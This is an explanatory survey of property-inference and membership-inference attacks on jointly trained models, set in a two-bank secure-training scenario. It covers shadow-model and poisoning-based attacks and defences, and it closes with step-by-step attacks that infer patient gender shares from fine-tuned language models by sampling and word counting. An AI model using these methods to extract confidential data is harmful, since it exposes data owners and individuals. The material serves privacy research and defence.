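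Zhang and colleagues' attacker applies the five-way attack to the old model and then the new one. If the same group still dominates, the attacker concludes that it also dominates in the newcomer's data. In tests on the Adult data, this conclusion was right nearly 100% of the time for an artificial attribute and between 63% and 86% of the time for gender, where guessing would give 50%.

The newcomer is more exposed than the founding members, because the change between the two versions comes from its records alone. When A and B trained the first model, A had no earlier version to compare it with. The same method works when an existing partner adds new data.

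### What the attacker has to have

Zhang and colleagues trained all their models without MPC or trusted hardware. MPC's approximations could blur small shifts in the probabilities, but both banks know the training program, so A can build the same approximations into its shadow models.

The attacker holds all the records for its shadow models, so it can train them without encryption and avoid the slowness of secure training. Capano and colleagues found that training on encrypted data can take servers about 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. At that rate, A could train 100 shadow models in a tenth of the time the banks need to train the real one.

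The need for auxiliary data is a more serious limit. In the experiments, the attacker's auxiliary records came from the same source as the victim's, and half of them had the attribute. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could set aside some of its own records or use a public dataset, generate artificial records from known statistics, or query the model with artificial records and keep those it classifies with high confidence. A large bank has plenty of customer records, but its shadow models are a good imitation only if income is related to the other features at B in the same way as at A. If B's high earners are mostly farmers and A's are mostly lawyers, the meta-classifier may mistake one difference for another. The experiments did not test the attack on such partners.

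The test also made the attack easier by allowing only two possible shares, each equally likely. Suppose A had good reason to think there was only a 20% chance that B's share was 67%. If an attack with 83% accuracy answered "67%", that chance would rise to 55%, which is only slightly better than even.

Other teams' results are as uneven as those in the table. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) describes a black-box attack on census data that used 32 shadow models for each possible share. It was right 86% of the time when distinguishing 5% from 15% Black people, but only 51% of the time when distinguishing 30% from 50% women. Zhang and colleagues' attack on gender in the Adult data was right 83% of the time on almost the same choice, between 33% and 50% in the pool. One likely reason for such differences is how strongly the attribute is connected to the rest of the data.

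The method has hardly changed. The attack in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) still trains shadow models on data with different proportions of the target property and feeds their combined outputs to a meta-classifier. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes a version for fine-tuned language models.

In all these versions, the attacker can learn only about properties it chose in advance. To learn about income, A must choose the threshold, list the possible shares and have auxiliary records sorted by income. Zhang and colleagues note that this rules out attributes with too many possible values to list, such as names. An attacker can still test whether something occurs in the data at all. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) treats this as a special case of property inference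 in which one of the two candidate shares is zero. A hospital could use it to check whether a rival has begun to treat patients with a particular disease.

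## What decides how much of the make-up leaks?

Zhang and colleagues' attack was 98% accurate for income in the census data but only 61% accurate for gender in the medical records. Part of the difference comes from how the sensitive attribute is related to the other columns. The type of model, the attacker's auxiliary data and the number of partners also affect how much leaks.

### How an unrelated attribute affects a model

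Let Y be the target, A the sensitive attribute and X the remaining features. A model that predicts Y from X can carry information about A even if A has no link to Y. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the model predicts education (Y) from income (X), and gender (A) is unrelated to education. Income depends on skill, which is linked to education, and on occupation, which is linked to gender, so how well income predicts education depends partly on gender.

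Suppose, for example, that half of the men and half of the women have a degree. Among people with a degree, 80% of the men and 60% of the women have a high income, compared with 40% and 20% among people without one. If a third of the people in the dataset are women, 68.8% of the high earners have a degree. If two thirds are women, 71.4% do. An accurate model learns this percentage, so its prediction for high earners depends on the share of women, even though gender is not in the table and does not predict education on its own.

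Gender helps predict education even when income is known. In this example, 75% of high-income women have a degree, compared with 67% of high-income men. If gender were a feature, the model could learn these two percentages separately, and neither depends on the share of women. Hartmann, Meynent and colleagues (2022), in *Distribution inference risks*, show that, in general, changing an attribute's share alters the relationship between features and target only if the attribute is not itself a feature. Removing a sensitive column can therefore create a leak.

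### Tests with an artificial attribute

Zhang and colleagues added an artificial attribute to the census data (Adult) and the medical records (Health). To control its links to the other variables, they altered the target, some of the features, or both so that these correlated with it. They altered only one feature in Adult, income, and three in Health. The attacker again had to tell whether the victim's share was 33% or 67%. The table gives the attack's accuracy in percent, first with the attribute in the training data and then without it.

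| The attribute is linked to | Logistic regression, Adult | Logistic regression, Health | Neural network, Adult | Neural network, Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target and some features | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 90 / 84 | 79 / 95 |
| Target only | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 98 / 98 | 74 / 98 |
| Some features only | 65 / 57 | 52 / 41 | 52 / 52 | 52 / 51 |
| Some features only, three features used in training | 79 / 75 | 78 / 72 | 51 / 45 | 54 / 63 |

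When the attribute was linked to the target, the attack was right at least 74% of the time. This link alone is enough for the make-up to leak, because the share of records with the attribute then changes how common each class is, and a classifier learns those class frequencies.

When the attribute was linked only to other features, the attack's accuracy was usually close to chance. However, it reached 72% to 79% against logistic regression trained on three features. With fewer unrelated features, the linked ones had more influence on the model. Neural networks did not show this effect.

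In the Health data, removing the attribute from the neural network's training raised the attack's accuracy from 74% to 98%. This fits Hartmann and colleagues' result, because the outputs of a network trained without the attribute have to change when the share changes.

### Why gender leaked from the census data

Gender leaked from the real Adult data, although these tests suggest it hardly should have. Zhang and colleagues' attack on gender was right 83% of the time, and 81% of the time when they left gender out of the training data. They found only a weak link between gender and education, the target, with a Cramér's V of 0.042 on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link).

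The number of features linked to an attribute probably explains much of this. In Adult, the artificial attribute affected one feature, whereas gender is linked to five of the eleven, including marital status, occupation and working hours. Each linked feature shifts the model's answers a little, and the attack combines the shifts. In the Health data, the number of medical claims is linked to 54 of 139 features and gender to 24, and the attack was more accurate for claims (75%) than for gender (61%). The evidence is limited because each dataset provides only two attributes to compare.

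The score of 0.042 also compares gender and education across the whole dataset. As in the invented example, gender may still help to predict education among people with the same job and income. The doctors' reviews are a more extreme case. A doctor's specialty has a correlation of only 0.009 with the rating, but the attack was right 74% of the time, presumably because people use different words to review eye doctors and children's doctors.

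In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) tested four pairs of task and hidden attribute in photographs of celebrities, with correlations of about 0, 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The attack was right 62%, 85%, 86% and 77% of the time, respectively, so stronger correlation did not consistently produce more leakage. Swapping the task and the attribute can also change the result. When a model predicted age from hand X-rays, the attack on the share of women was right 94.5% of the time on average. When a model predicted sex from the same images, the attack on the share of younger patients reached 99.8%. A bank therefore cannot rule out leakage by checking that an attribute has little correlation with the target.

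### Better models can leak more

Hartmann and colleagues used artificial data to separate three causes of leakage.

- **The relationship between features and target depends on the make-up of the data.** Their example is a sports shop whose model predicts who will buy a surfboard. If sales rise in June, July and August, a competitor can conclude that the customers live in the northern hemisphere. The more accurately the model learns this relationship, the more it reveals.
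- **The model is too simple for the data.** Suppose the true rule is y = x + 1, but the model can only fit y = bx. Records with x = 1 and x = 3 give a best slope b of 1.4, and records with x = 2 and x = 6 give 1.2. The rule is the same in both cases, but the slope reveals which values of x were in the data. A better model would not leak in this way.
- **There are too few training records.** Chance then affects the fitted slope, and it does so more when the values of x lie close together. An extreme slope therefore suggests a narrow range of values. This effect fades as the dataset grows.

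Small-sample effects should be minor for two banks with hundreds of thousands of customers, and the banks can choose a model that fits the data well. But a large sample and a good fit don't remove leakage through the relationship itself, because the purpose of the training is to learn that relationship.

Suri and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data, where more accurate models tended to leak more. In most cases leakage was already high after a single pass over the training data, before the model was good at its task. It fell once the model began to overfit, but overfitting makes membership inference easier.

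### A game between trainer and attacker

Any useful model reveals some statistics, for instance that launderers often send money abroad. Suri and Evans wanted a definition that separates this intended learning from an attack, and they wrote it as a game:

1. The trainer and the attacker both know the general population, such as bank customers, and two ways of drawing a dataset from it, such as with 33% or with 67% high earners.
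2. The trainer picks one of the two at random, draws a dataset and trains a model on it.
3. The attacker gets access to the model and guesses which of the two the trainer picked.

The attacker's advantage measures how much the guess depends on the truth:

advantage = | Pr[guess 67% if the share is 67%] − Pr[guess 67% if the share is 33%] |

Blind guessing has an advantage of 0 and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1. An attacker who is right 83% of the time in both cases has an advantage of 0.83 − 0.17 = 0.66. To represent pooled training, the trainer would also add the attacker's own records before training.

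In the game, the attacker has two particular shares in mind. Hartmann and colleagues extend it to any set of possible shares and measure how much closer the attacker gets to the true share than the best blind guess does. If every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the best blind guess is 50%, which is off by 25 percentage points on average.

### Converting accuracy into records

Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare attacks, because telling 50% from 52% is much harder than telling 50% from 100%. This is why Suri and Evans express accuracy as an equivalent number n of randomly chosen records. For an attack with accuracy ω and two possible shares, of which α is the smaller and β the larger, their theorem gives

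n = log(4ω(1 − ω)) / log(max(α/β, (1 − β)/(1 − α)))

The attack on gender in Adult has an accuracy of 83%, and the possible shares are 33% and 67%. The numerator is log(4 × 0.83 × 0.17) = −0.572. Both ratios in the denominator are 0.33/0.67 = 0.493, whose logarithm is −0.708. The result is 0.81, or less than one record.

The formula gives only the minimum number of records, because the theorem uses an upper limit on what n records can reveal. For one record, this limit is an accuracy of 86%, but an attacker who looks up one customer is right only 67% of the time. The formula can therefore give a value below 1 for an accuracy of 83%, even though bank A had to look up seven customers to reach that accuracy in the earlier calculation. A value below 1 does not make an attack harmless. The formula is more useful for comparing attacks. An accuracy of 95% is worth at least three records if the shares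 are 50% and 100%, but at least 42 if they are 50% and 52%.

For attacks that estimate the share itself, Suri and Evans divide α(1 − α) by the squared error, where α is now the true share. An error of 3 points on a true share of 50% corresponds to 0.25 / 0.0009, or about 278 records. On average, their estimates of the share of women corresponded to 269 records for the X-ray model but only about 9 for the census model. They could not explain why the X-ray data leaked so much more.

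### Type of access

Suri and colleagues developed a black-box attack that needs no meta-classifier. The attacker trains 50 shadow models for each possible make-up and forms pairs with one model from each group. For each pair, the attacker checks which model's probabilities are closer to the real model's. The attacker then takes a vote across the pairs. The table compares this attack with Zhang and colleagues' attack and Ganju and colleagues' white-box method on models trained by a single organisation. It shows the percentage of correct answers when the attacker had to tell a share of 50% from one of 20%.

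| Model's task | Hidden share | Zhang and colleagues | Voting attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, census | Women | 53 | 90 | 79 |
| Surgical procedure, hospital records | Women | 50 | 89 | 50 |
| Smile, photographs | Women | 58 | 90 | 58 |
| Open mouth, photographs | Wavy hair | 52 | 57 | 92 |
| Age, X-rays | Women | 95 | 99.9 | 99 |

The voting attack beat the white-box attack in ten of twelve such comparisons, so keeping the classifier encrypted gives bank B little protection if bank A can still query it and see the probabilities. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, because the hospital model would have seemed not to leak at all under Zhang and colleagues' method.

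Returning only the predicted class helps a little. The voting attack's average accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.3% for women in the census data and from 99.8% to 96.3% for age in the X-ray data. Limiting the number of queries does not seem to help much, since Zhang and colleagues found little difference between 200 and 1,000 queries on the Amazon data.

### Type of model

Simple models leaked more than neural networks in both teams' tests. On the Adult data with the artificial attribute, Zhang and colleagues' attack was right 84.5% of the time on average against logistic regression and 71.3% against neural networks. On census data, Suri and colleagues measured an attack accuracy of 87.1% against linear models and random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 72.6% against neural networks. Logistic regression suits the two banks because it takes little computation to train under MPC,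 but it may also leak more than a neural network.

The attack works better when the attacker's shadow models resemble the real one. Against a two-layer neural network, it was 82.5% accurate with shadow models of the same type but only 56.6% accurate with linear ones. An outsider may have to guess the real model's type, whereas a partner in pooled training knows it.

The number of classes may also matter. On the Amazon data, the attack did best when the model sorted products into only two classes, the same number as the banks' classifier has. Zhang and colleagues suspect that with fewer classes the meta-classifier has fewer numbers to process and learns more easily.

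### The gap between the shares and the attacker's data

Two possible shares of a group in the training data are easier to distinguish when they are further apart. Suri and Evans needed a gap of about 50 percentage points to reach 75% accuracy for women in the census data, but only 20 points in the X-ray data. Their attacks could almost perfectly detect when the census data contained no women or no men.

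An attacker who tries to guess the make-up more precisely is also less likely to be right. Berthold (2025) describes this trade-off in *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, a TU Wien thesis in which the attacker chose among up to 20 ranges.

The attack was less accurate with a smaller auxiliary dataset. When Zhang and colleagues cut that dataset from 10,000 records to 4,000, accuracy fell from 98% to 84% for income in the Adult data and from 75% to 67% for medical claims in the Health data. When they cut it from 1,500 records to 400 for the Crime data, accuracy for income fell from 78% to 62%.

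The auxiliary data also has to match the victim's in everything but the share being inferred. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) notes that such data is hard to construct for several properties at once, and Berthold considers the assumption of a close match unrealistic in many situations.

### More partners

Each additional partner reduces the others' influence on the model. If all parties are the same size and bank B's share of high earners is 67% instead of 33%, the pooled share is higher by 34 percentage points divided by the number of parties. The last column shows roughly how many random records from the pool an attacker would need to detect this difference with 83% accuracy, based on ordinary sampling error.

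| Equal parties | Change in the pooled share | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17 points | 30 |
| 3 | 11.3 points | 70 |
| 5 | 6.8 points | 180 |
| 10 | 3.4 points | 700 |

The calculation assumes that bank A knows the other partners' shares, which it normally does not. With ten parties, if the eight banks other than A and B each had a share five points higher than A assumed, the pool's share would rise by 4 points. Doubling B's share would raise it by less, so A could not tell which had happened.

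Dilution protects a single small partner but not the group. If all nine of A's partners have 67% high earners instead of 33%, the pooled share rises by 30.6 points, so A can learn more about its competitors together than it could about one partner. A large partner also remains exposed. If B owns half of all the records, the same change in B's share of high earners moves the pooled share by 17 points, however many others take part.

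In federated learning, the attacker sees more than the finished model, so dilution is weaker. Melis and colleagues tested their attack on updates with 4 to 30 participants. With 12, it scored about 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and for some review writers it hardly weakened as the number of participants grew. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that infers a property of one participant's data from the summed updates of many rounds. This attack became more accurate with more rounds and less accurate with more participants.

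### Attacks that need no shadow models

Generative models allow a much simpler attack because they produce new data that resembles their training data. *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) studies models that generate graphs, which are networks of linked points. The attacker has the model generate graphs and uses their properties, such as the average number of links per point, as estimates for the training graphs. This requires neither shadow models nor auxiliary data.

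*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* describes a similar attack on fine-tuned language models, which counts how often a property appears in the text they generate. Bank A cannot sample customers this way from a classifier like the banks', which only produces probabilities for the records it is given. Bank A still needs its own records to query the model, and usually shadow models to interpret the outputs. For the voting attack, five shadow models per make-up were enough in most cases, and Suri and colleagues gained only a few points of accuracy by going from 50 to 400.

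## What can a participant gain by corrupting its own data?

In Zhang and colleagues' attack, bank A contributes its true records and only studies the finished classifier. If A alters some of its records before training, it can make the classifier reveal more about bank B's customers. Secure training hides the altered records along with the rest of A's table.

### Why nobody notices

If the banks pooled their files openly, an analyst at B might see that A had marked implausibly many high earners as suspicious. Under MPC the table exists only as random-looking shares, so nobody can inspect it. The usual methods of cleaning training data therefore don't carry over directly, as Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) point out in *UTrace*. Trusted hardware has the same problem, because attestation shows which program is running but not whether the records it receives are true.

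Security against malicious parties doesn't stop a participant from submitting false data either, because the trusted person imagined in the security definition would also have accepted a false table. According to *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), the usual definition leaves out data owners who alter their data.

Malicious security protects against parties that break the rules of the computation. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks by such parties. When two servers multiply shared numbers, a cheating server can add an error of its choice to the product without seeing either number. If it adds a very large number to a customer's score, the three-piece function from SecureML returns 1 whatever the customer's features are. In the paper's simulations, a cheating server could use such errors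 to corrupt models and reconstruct exact training records, with almost no risk of detection.

Protocols with malicious security stop this but run more slowly. In the SafeNet tests, one pass of logistic regression on three servers took 2.6 seconds with honest-but-curious security and 32.5 seconds with malicious security. But the slower protocol still computes correctly on A's false records.

### Making the answer depend on the rival's customers

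*Property Inference from Poisoning* (Chase, Ghosh and Mahloujifar, 2021) was the first paper to use altered records to learn aggregate information. The attacker takes records that have the property of interest and gives them all the same label.

Suppose B contributes 9,000 records and A contributes 1,000. A's records are all of high earners, whom A has falsely marked "suspicious". One in ten high earners fits a certain profile, and B's investigators have flagged 40% of B's customers who fit it. A wants to know whether 30% or 70% of B's customers are high earners.

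| | 30% high earners at B | 70% high earners at B |
|---|---|---|
| B's customers with the profile | 270 | 630 |
| Of these, flagged | 108 | 252 |
| A's false records with the profile | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged in the pool | 208 of 370 (56%) | 352 of 730 (48%) |

An accurate classifier labels this profile "suspicious" in the first case and "ordinary" in the second, so A learns the answer from the predicted class alone. Without the false records, the share would be 40% and the prediction "ordinary" in both cases. The attack works because A adds a fixed number of records to a group whose size it wants to know, and those records shift the share more when the group is small.

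In general, let p be the altered share of the pool, t the share of B's customers with the property, and q the share of them with a given profile who were already flagged. Bayes' rule gives the flagged share after the attack:

(p + t(1 − p)q) / (p + t(1 − p))

With p = 10%, the predicted class differs between the two cases for every profile with q between about 32% and 42%. Chase and colleagues prove that the attack succeeds if there are enough such profiles and the classifier is close to the best possible one. Better training therefore doesn't protect B. The attack can also work when an attribute is unrelated to the classifier's task, because A's false records create a connection between them.

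### The first experiments

Chase and colleagues' attacker sees only predicted classes and works as follows:

1. It draws records with the property from its auxiliary data, or records without it if most of the victim's records are likely to have it. It gives them all the label that is rarer in that group.
2. It trains a set of models and picks query records on which they disagree, with between 30% and 70% voting for the same class.
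3. It trains shadow models for both possible shares, always including the altered records, and trains a simple meta-classifier on their answers.

One target was a model that predicts income from census data. The table gives the attack's accuracy in percent. For comparison, it includes Ganju and colleagues' white-box attack, which does not alter the training data.

| Hidden share | No altered records | With altered records | White-box attack |
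|---|---|---|---|
| Women, 40% or 60% | 61 | 99 (3% altered) | 96 |
| Black people, 10% or 25% | 55 | 97 (5% altered) | 95 |
| A random attribute, 5% or 15% | 50 | 100 (5% altered) | 52 |

The random attribute had no connection to anything else in the data. The attack with altered records used 100 shadow models, while the white-box attack used 1,000. Chase and colleagues also attacked a spam filter trained on emails from the energy company Enron, to find out whether 5% or 10% of the emails had a negative tone. The data had no column for tone, but a program could infer it from the words. With about 10% of records altered, the attack was right more than 90% of the time in all their main experiments.

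These results weaken one argument for assuming that a partner uses its true data, that false records would spoil its own classifier. The altered records made the models predict the attacker's label more often, but the models got worse only gradually. If two banks contribute equally, 5% of the pool is a tenth of A's own table. But in one email test, raising the share of false records beyond about 30% obscured the information about the victim and made the attack less accurate.

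The attack's accuracy fell from 100% against neural networks with one hidden layer to 81% against those with five. It rose back to 92% when the deepest network was trained on 10,000 records instead of 1,000 and the attacker used more shadow models. Large banks should therefore not rely on a complex model for protection.

### Fewer altered records

An attacker who also sees the probabilities needs fewer false records. In the worked example, suppose B had flagged only 4% of the customers with the profile, which is more realistic for money laundering. After the attack, the flagged share is 30% if B has few high earners and 17% if it has many. The model predicts "ordinary" in both cases, so the attacker needs the probabilities to tell them apart.

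*SNAP* (Chaudhari, Abascal and colleagues, 2022) bases an attack on this difference. Altering records also brings the model's answers for the targeted group closer together, so a few shadow models, at most four for each possible share, are enough to find a threshold between the two cases without a meta-classifier. With 0.4% of the records altered, the attack was 96% accurate at telling whether women working in sales made up 1% or 3.5% of the people in census data.

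Larger groups required more false records, typically 5% of the training data for 90% accuracy. Chaudhari and colleagues reduced this to 1.5% by altering records from only part of the group, such as unmarried white men when estimating the share of white men. Eight altered records were enough to tell, with 95% accuracy, whether a small group was present at all.

Chaudhari and colleagues compared SNAP with Chase and colleagues' older attack, which they had to rebuild because its code was not public. Each attack was used to infer whether 30% or 50% of the people were women. With 3% of records altered, SNAP was right 91% of the time and took 14 seconds, while the older attack was right 57% of the time and took 768 seconds. The set-up may explain part of the accuracy gap, since Chase and colleagues had reported 99% accuracy on a similar question with the same share of altered records.

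SNAP can also estimate a share without a list of candidate values. In data where 10.2% of people were Black, it estimated 17.5% with no altered records and 10.3% with 1% altered. With 5% altered, it estimated that 50.0% of people were women, when the true share was 52.1%, but that accuracy is less impressive because the search starts at 50%.

### Making one customer stand out

A participant can also expose an individual by altering its own records. Membership inference works best on outliers, records so unlike the rest that adding one noticeably changes the model. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can turn an ordinary record into an outlier.

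The principle is easiest to see in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds, for example, the five most similar training records and returns their majority label. Suppose A wants to know whether B's data includes a certain customer whose true label is "ordinary". A contributes four copies of her record, two marked "ordinary" and two "suspicious", plus a slightly different copy marked "suspicious". A then queries the classifier once with her record. If B has it, the five closest records are the four exact copies and B's own, and "ordinary" wins by three to two. Otherwise, the slightly different copy comes fifth and "suspicious" wins by three to two.

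Neural networks don't allow such an exact tie, so Tramèr and colleagues added copies of the target to the training data, all with the same wrong label. These copies push the model towards that label, while the genuine record, if present, noticeably pushes it back towards the correct one. In one test, models identified a photograph of a ship with at least 99.98% confidence whether or not they had trained on it. With 16 mislabelled copies added, their confidence that it showed a ship was between 0.4% and 28.5% if they had trained on the genuine photograph and at most 2.4% if they had not.

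Adding eight corrupted copies of a photograph to a training set of about 25,000 raised the share of members that the attack found from 7% to 59%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-members. The photographs that had been hardest to attack lost the most protection. For the hardest 5%, four copies raised the share found from 0.1% to 43%. A customer therefore can't rely on resembling many others for protection, at least if the attacker knows her record.

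Tramèr and colleagues also tested two parties that each contribute half of the data. The attacker gave all 12,500 of its photographs the same label, without targeting anyone in particular. This raised the share of the victim's records it found from 9% to 16% at the same rate of false alarms. To find half of them, it wrongly flagged 3% of non-members instead of 24%. Bank B would probably notice such a crude attack from the classifier's poor performance, and the study did not require the attacker to be discreet. Attacking 250 chosen photographs at once did less damage, lowering the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%.

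Tramèr and colleagues conclude that neural networks are a poor choice of "ideal functionality", the computation an MPC protocol is meant to carry out securely. MPC was designed for computations whose results reveal a known amount of information, as when two millionaires compute which of them is richer and learn exactly one bit. Nobody can say how much a neural network reveals, and a party that follows the protocol exactly can make it reveal more by choosing its inputs.

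*TabPATE* (2026) found the same effect in a newer kind of model, which receives labelled records as examples with each query instead of training on them. Twenty mislabelled copies raised the average membership score from 0.73 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The attack was almost perfect on German credit records but reached only 0.83 on data about blood donors. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) instead uses altered data to make membership tests unreliable.

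### Checking records inside the protocol

The servers can test each party's table while it is still in shares and announce only whether it passed. ACORN (2022) validates inputs for secure aggregation, and HOLMES (2023) tests the distribution of data in joint training. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (2023) covers the related task of proving that training data has a certain make-up.

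Such checks can reject an age of 900 or an implausibly large update, but they are much less useful here because A's altered records describe plausible customers and only the labels are false. A distribution test might catch 1,000 high earners marked "suspicious" if the banks had agreed beforehand on a normal number, but it would be unlikely to catch eight. The test also has to allow for legitimate differences between the banks, and it would leak aggregate information if it revealed more than a pass or fail.

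Rose and colleagues' UTrace is used after training. When the model makes a suspicious mistake, UTrace ranks the parties by how much their records contributed to it. The calculation runs under MPC, so the records stay hidden. The method was effective against ten kinds of poisoning, but those attacks aimed to cause wrong predictions, whereas Bank A only wants information. A's false records might still make the classifier flag innocent customers of B, and B could then ask for a trace.

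### One model per party

In SafeNet, each party trains a model on its own data instead of training one jointly. It then sends the servers shares of its model and a few test records. The servers discard models that do badly on the combined test records, and the remaining models vote on each query.

Local training also takes much less time and communication. For a neural network that recognises clothing, with ten parties and four servers, SafeNet needed 356 seconds and 76 gigabytes of traffic under malicious security. Ten passes of ordinary secure training would take almost four hours and 2,800 gigabytes. Each SafeNet prediction took 26 milliseconds instead of 3.5. When one party planted a hidden trigger in its data, the jointly trained model gave the attacker's chosen answer for every image with the trigger, and SafeNet never did. On CIFAR-10, SafeNet reached 62.8% accuracy, compared with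 about 65% for a model trained on the combined data. The loss in accuracy grows when the parties' data differ more.

Voting needs an honest majority. If every honest model is wrong 10% of the time, SafeNet's formula allows eight corrupt parties out of 20 and one out of three, but none out of two. For the two banks, voting keeps A's false records from influencing B's model, but it also creates a new privacy risk. A knows how its own model votes, so it can often work out B's vote from the result. It can then study a model trained on B's customers alone, without its own records diluting them.

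The servers can add noise to the votes. Replacing one party's whole model changes two vote counts by one each, so Laplace noise with scale 2/ε hides a party's entire dataset, including its aggregate information, for a single answer. With ε = 1, however, the noise is usually about as large as the two votes cast by two banks, or larger. The privacy loss also adds up over queries, and inference attacks make hundreds of them. This defence suits projects with many parties and few queries.

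### Limiting influence

Limiting how many records each party may contribute does little to prevent these attacks. With ten equal parties, each supplies 10% of the pool, which is more than most of the attacks need.

Another option is to limit the influence of each record. Tramèr and colleagues capped each record's loss, which measures how wrong the model is about the record and determines how much the record changes the parameters. A moderate cap made the attack on chosen photographs much weaker, and under that cap, adding more than one mislabelled copy reduced the attack's success. But the cap barely affected ordinary membership inference, and it had no effect on the attacker who mislabelled half of the pool. A very strict cap brought ordinary membership inference close to chance, but altered records could still triple its success, and the model's accuracy fell from 91% to 87%.

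Differential privacy is a stronger limit, because its guarantee for each record holds for any dataset, including one with altered records. It therefore protects the individual customer against Tramèr and colleagues' attack, though the noise added in training usually makes the model less accurate.

Differential privacy does not protect the share of high earners, because noise that hides a single customer barely obscures the difference between 56% and 48%. Chase and colleagues expect it to hinder their attack only if it also makes the classifier less accurate.

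## Does the same leakage appear in fine-tuned language models?

A fine-tuned language model writes text that resembles the data it was tuned on, so an attacker can try to read one party's share of that data directly from what it writes.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues tested this in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025). Their benchmark, PropInfer, uses ChatDoctor, a collection of patients' questions and doctors' replies. The attacker tries to infer what share of the patients are women, or what share have a certain kind of complaint.

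### Two ways to learn from a conversation

A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the total penalty for its predictions. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token given a probability of 25% adds 1.39 to the total, and one given 50% adds 0.69.

Suppose a patient writes that she is 30 weeks pregnant and has swollen ankles, and the doctor advises her to have her blood pressure checked. In answer-only mode, only the tokens of the doctor's reply count towards the penalty. With I for the general instruction, x for the patient's question and y for the reply, the penalty is

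−Σ log f(yᵢ | I, x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

In whole-conversation mode, every token t counts, including the patient's:

−Σ log f(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

A hospital that wants a chatbot to answer patients would choose answer-only mode, in which the model learns how doctors reply to a given patient but isn't trained on what patients write. Whole-conversation mode suits a program that also helps patients phrase their questions. In this mode, the model learns to write the questions too, and therefore how often they come from women.

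### Sampling text and counting

The simpler of the two attacks needs only the ability to send the model text and read the continuation:

1. The attacker gives the model an opening such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question." and lets it continue.
2. It collects 2,000 texts for each of three openings.
3. It has another language model, GPT-4o, label the patient in each text as female, male or unclear.
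4. It discards the unclear texts, calculates the share of women among the rest and averages the results for the three openings.

One weakness is that the third step leaves too many texts from women if women mention their sex more often than men do. This problem did not arise in the experiments because Huang and colleagues tuned the models only on conversations that made the patient's gender clear. A hospital's real records would include many conversations that don't.

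### Learning from word frequencies

The second attack uses shadow models and auxiliary conversations:

1. The attacker builds datasets with 20%, 30% and so on up to 80% women and fine-tunes five or six shadow models for each share.
2. It has each shadow model write about 100,000 texts per opening and records what proportion of them contain each word.
3. It selects the words whose frequency best predicts the share of women.
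4. It trains a meta-classifier that turns these frequencies into a percentage, then applies it to the real model.

For Llama-1 in whole-conversation mode, the selected words included "his", "her" and "female", all strongly correlated with the share of women. In answer-only mode, the correlations were weaker and the words came from medical advice, such as "ovaries" and "spotting". For Llama-3, the selected words included "cigarette", "quit" and "nifedipine", a blood-pressure drug. All three became rarer as the share of women rose, presumably because doctors in this collection discussed smoking and blood pressure more often with men.

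The word-frequency attack takes far more computation. Fine-tuning one model on 6,500 conversations took between 1.5 and 3 hours on two graphics cards, so fine-tuning 35 shadow models would take about two to four days, not counting the time to generate text from them.

### Errors for gender

Huang and colleagues tuned nine models in each mode, three for each true share. The table shows how far off the estimates for Llama-3 were on average, in percentage points. The last row shows the average error of an attacker who always answers 50%.

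| Method | Answers only: 30% | 50% | 70% | Whole conversation: 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 23.6 | 5.8 | 14.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Word frequencies | 8.3 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Asking the model for the percentage | 14.3 | 4.9 | 19.9 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 16.2 |
| Always answering 50% | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In whole-conversation mode, estimates from sampling were off by about one percentage point. With 500 generated texts, the error was below two points, about what chance alone would cause in a random sample of 500 real patients. By Suri and Evans's measure, the result for a true share of 50% leaks as much as several hundred randomly chosen records would, compared with about nine for their attack on the share of women in the census data.

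In answer-only mode, sampling was no better than always answering 50%, probably because the model still writes patients' questions much as it did before tuning. Untuned Llama-1 described a woman in 64% of the texts with a clear gender. After tuning on data with 30% women, the attack was off by 36.5 points, which puts its estimate at 66.5%. With 50% women it was off by 15.5 points, and with 70% by only 1.5. These errors are consistent with an estimate that stayed between about 65% and 70% while the true share rose from 30% to 70%.

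Word frequencies did better in this mode, with errors of 7 to 11 points, because the doctor's replies also depend on whether the patient is a woman. These errors may be slightly lower than usual, since all three true shares were among the seven that the attacker had used for its shadow models. Knowing the base model also helped the attacker in answer-only mode. When Huang and colleagues attacked Llama-1 with shadow models based on Llama-3, the error rose from about 7 points to about 20 in that mode but changed little in whole-conversation mode.

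*Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, a 2026 paper from the same group, repeated the gender test on Llama-1. It proposes further training of the tuned model as a defence. Without a defence, estimates from sampling were off by 3.5 points in whole-conversation mode and 18 points in answer-only mode. Estimates from word frequencies were off by 3.3 and 10 points. Always answering 50% would be off by 13 points on average.

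### Diagnoses and rarer topics

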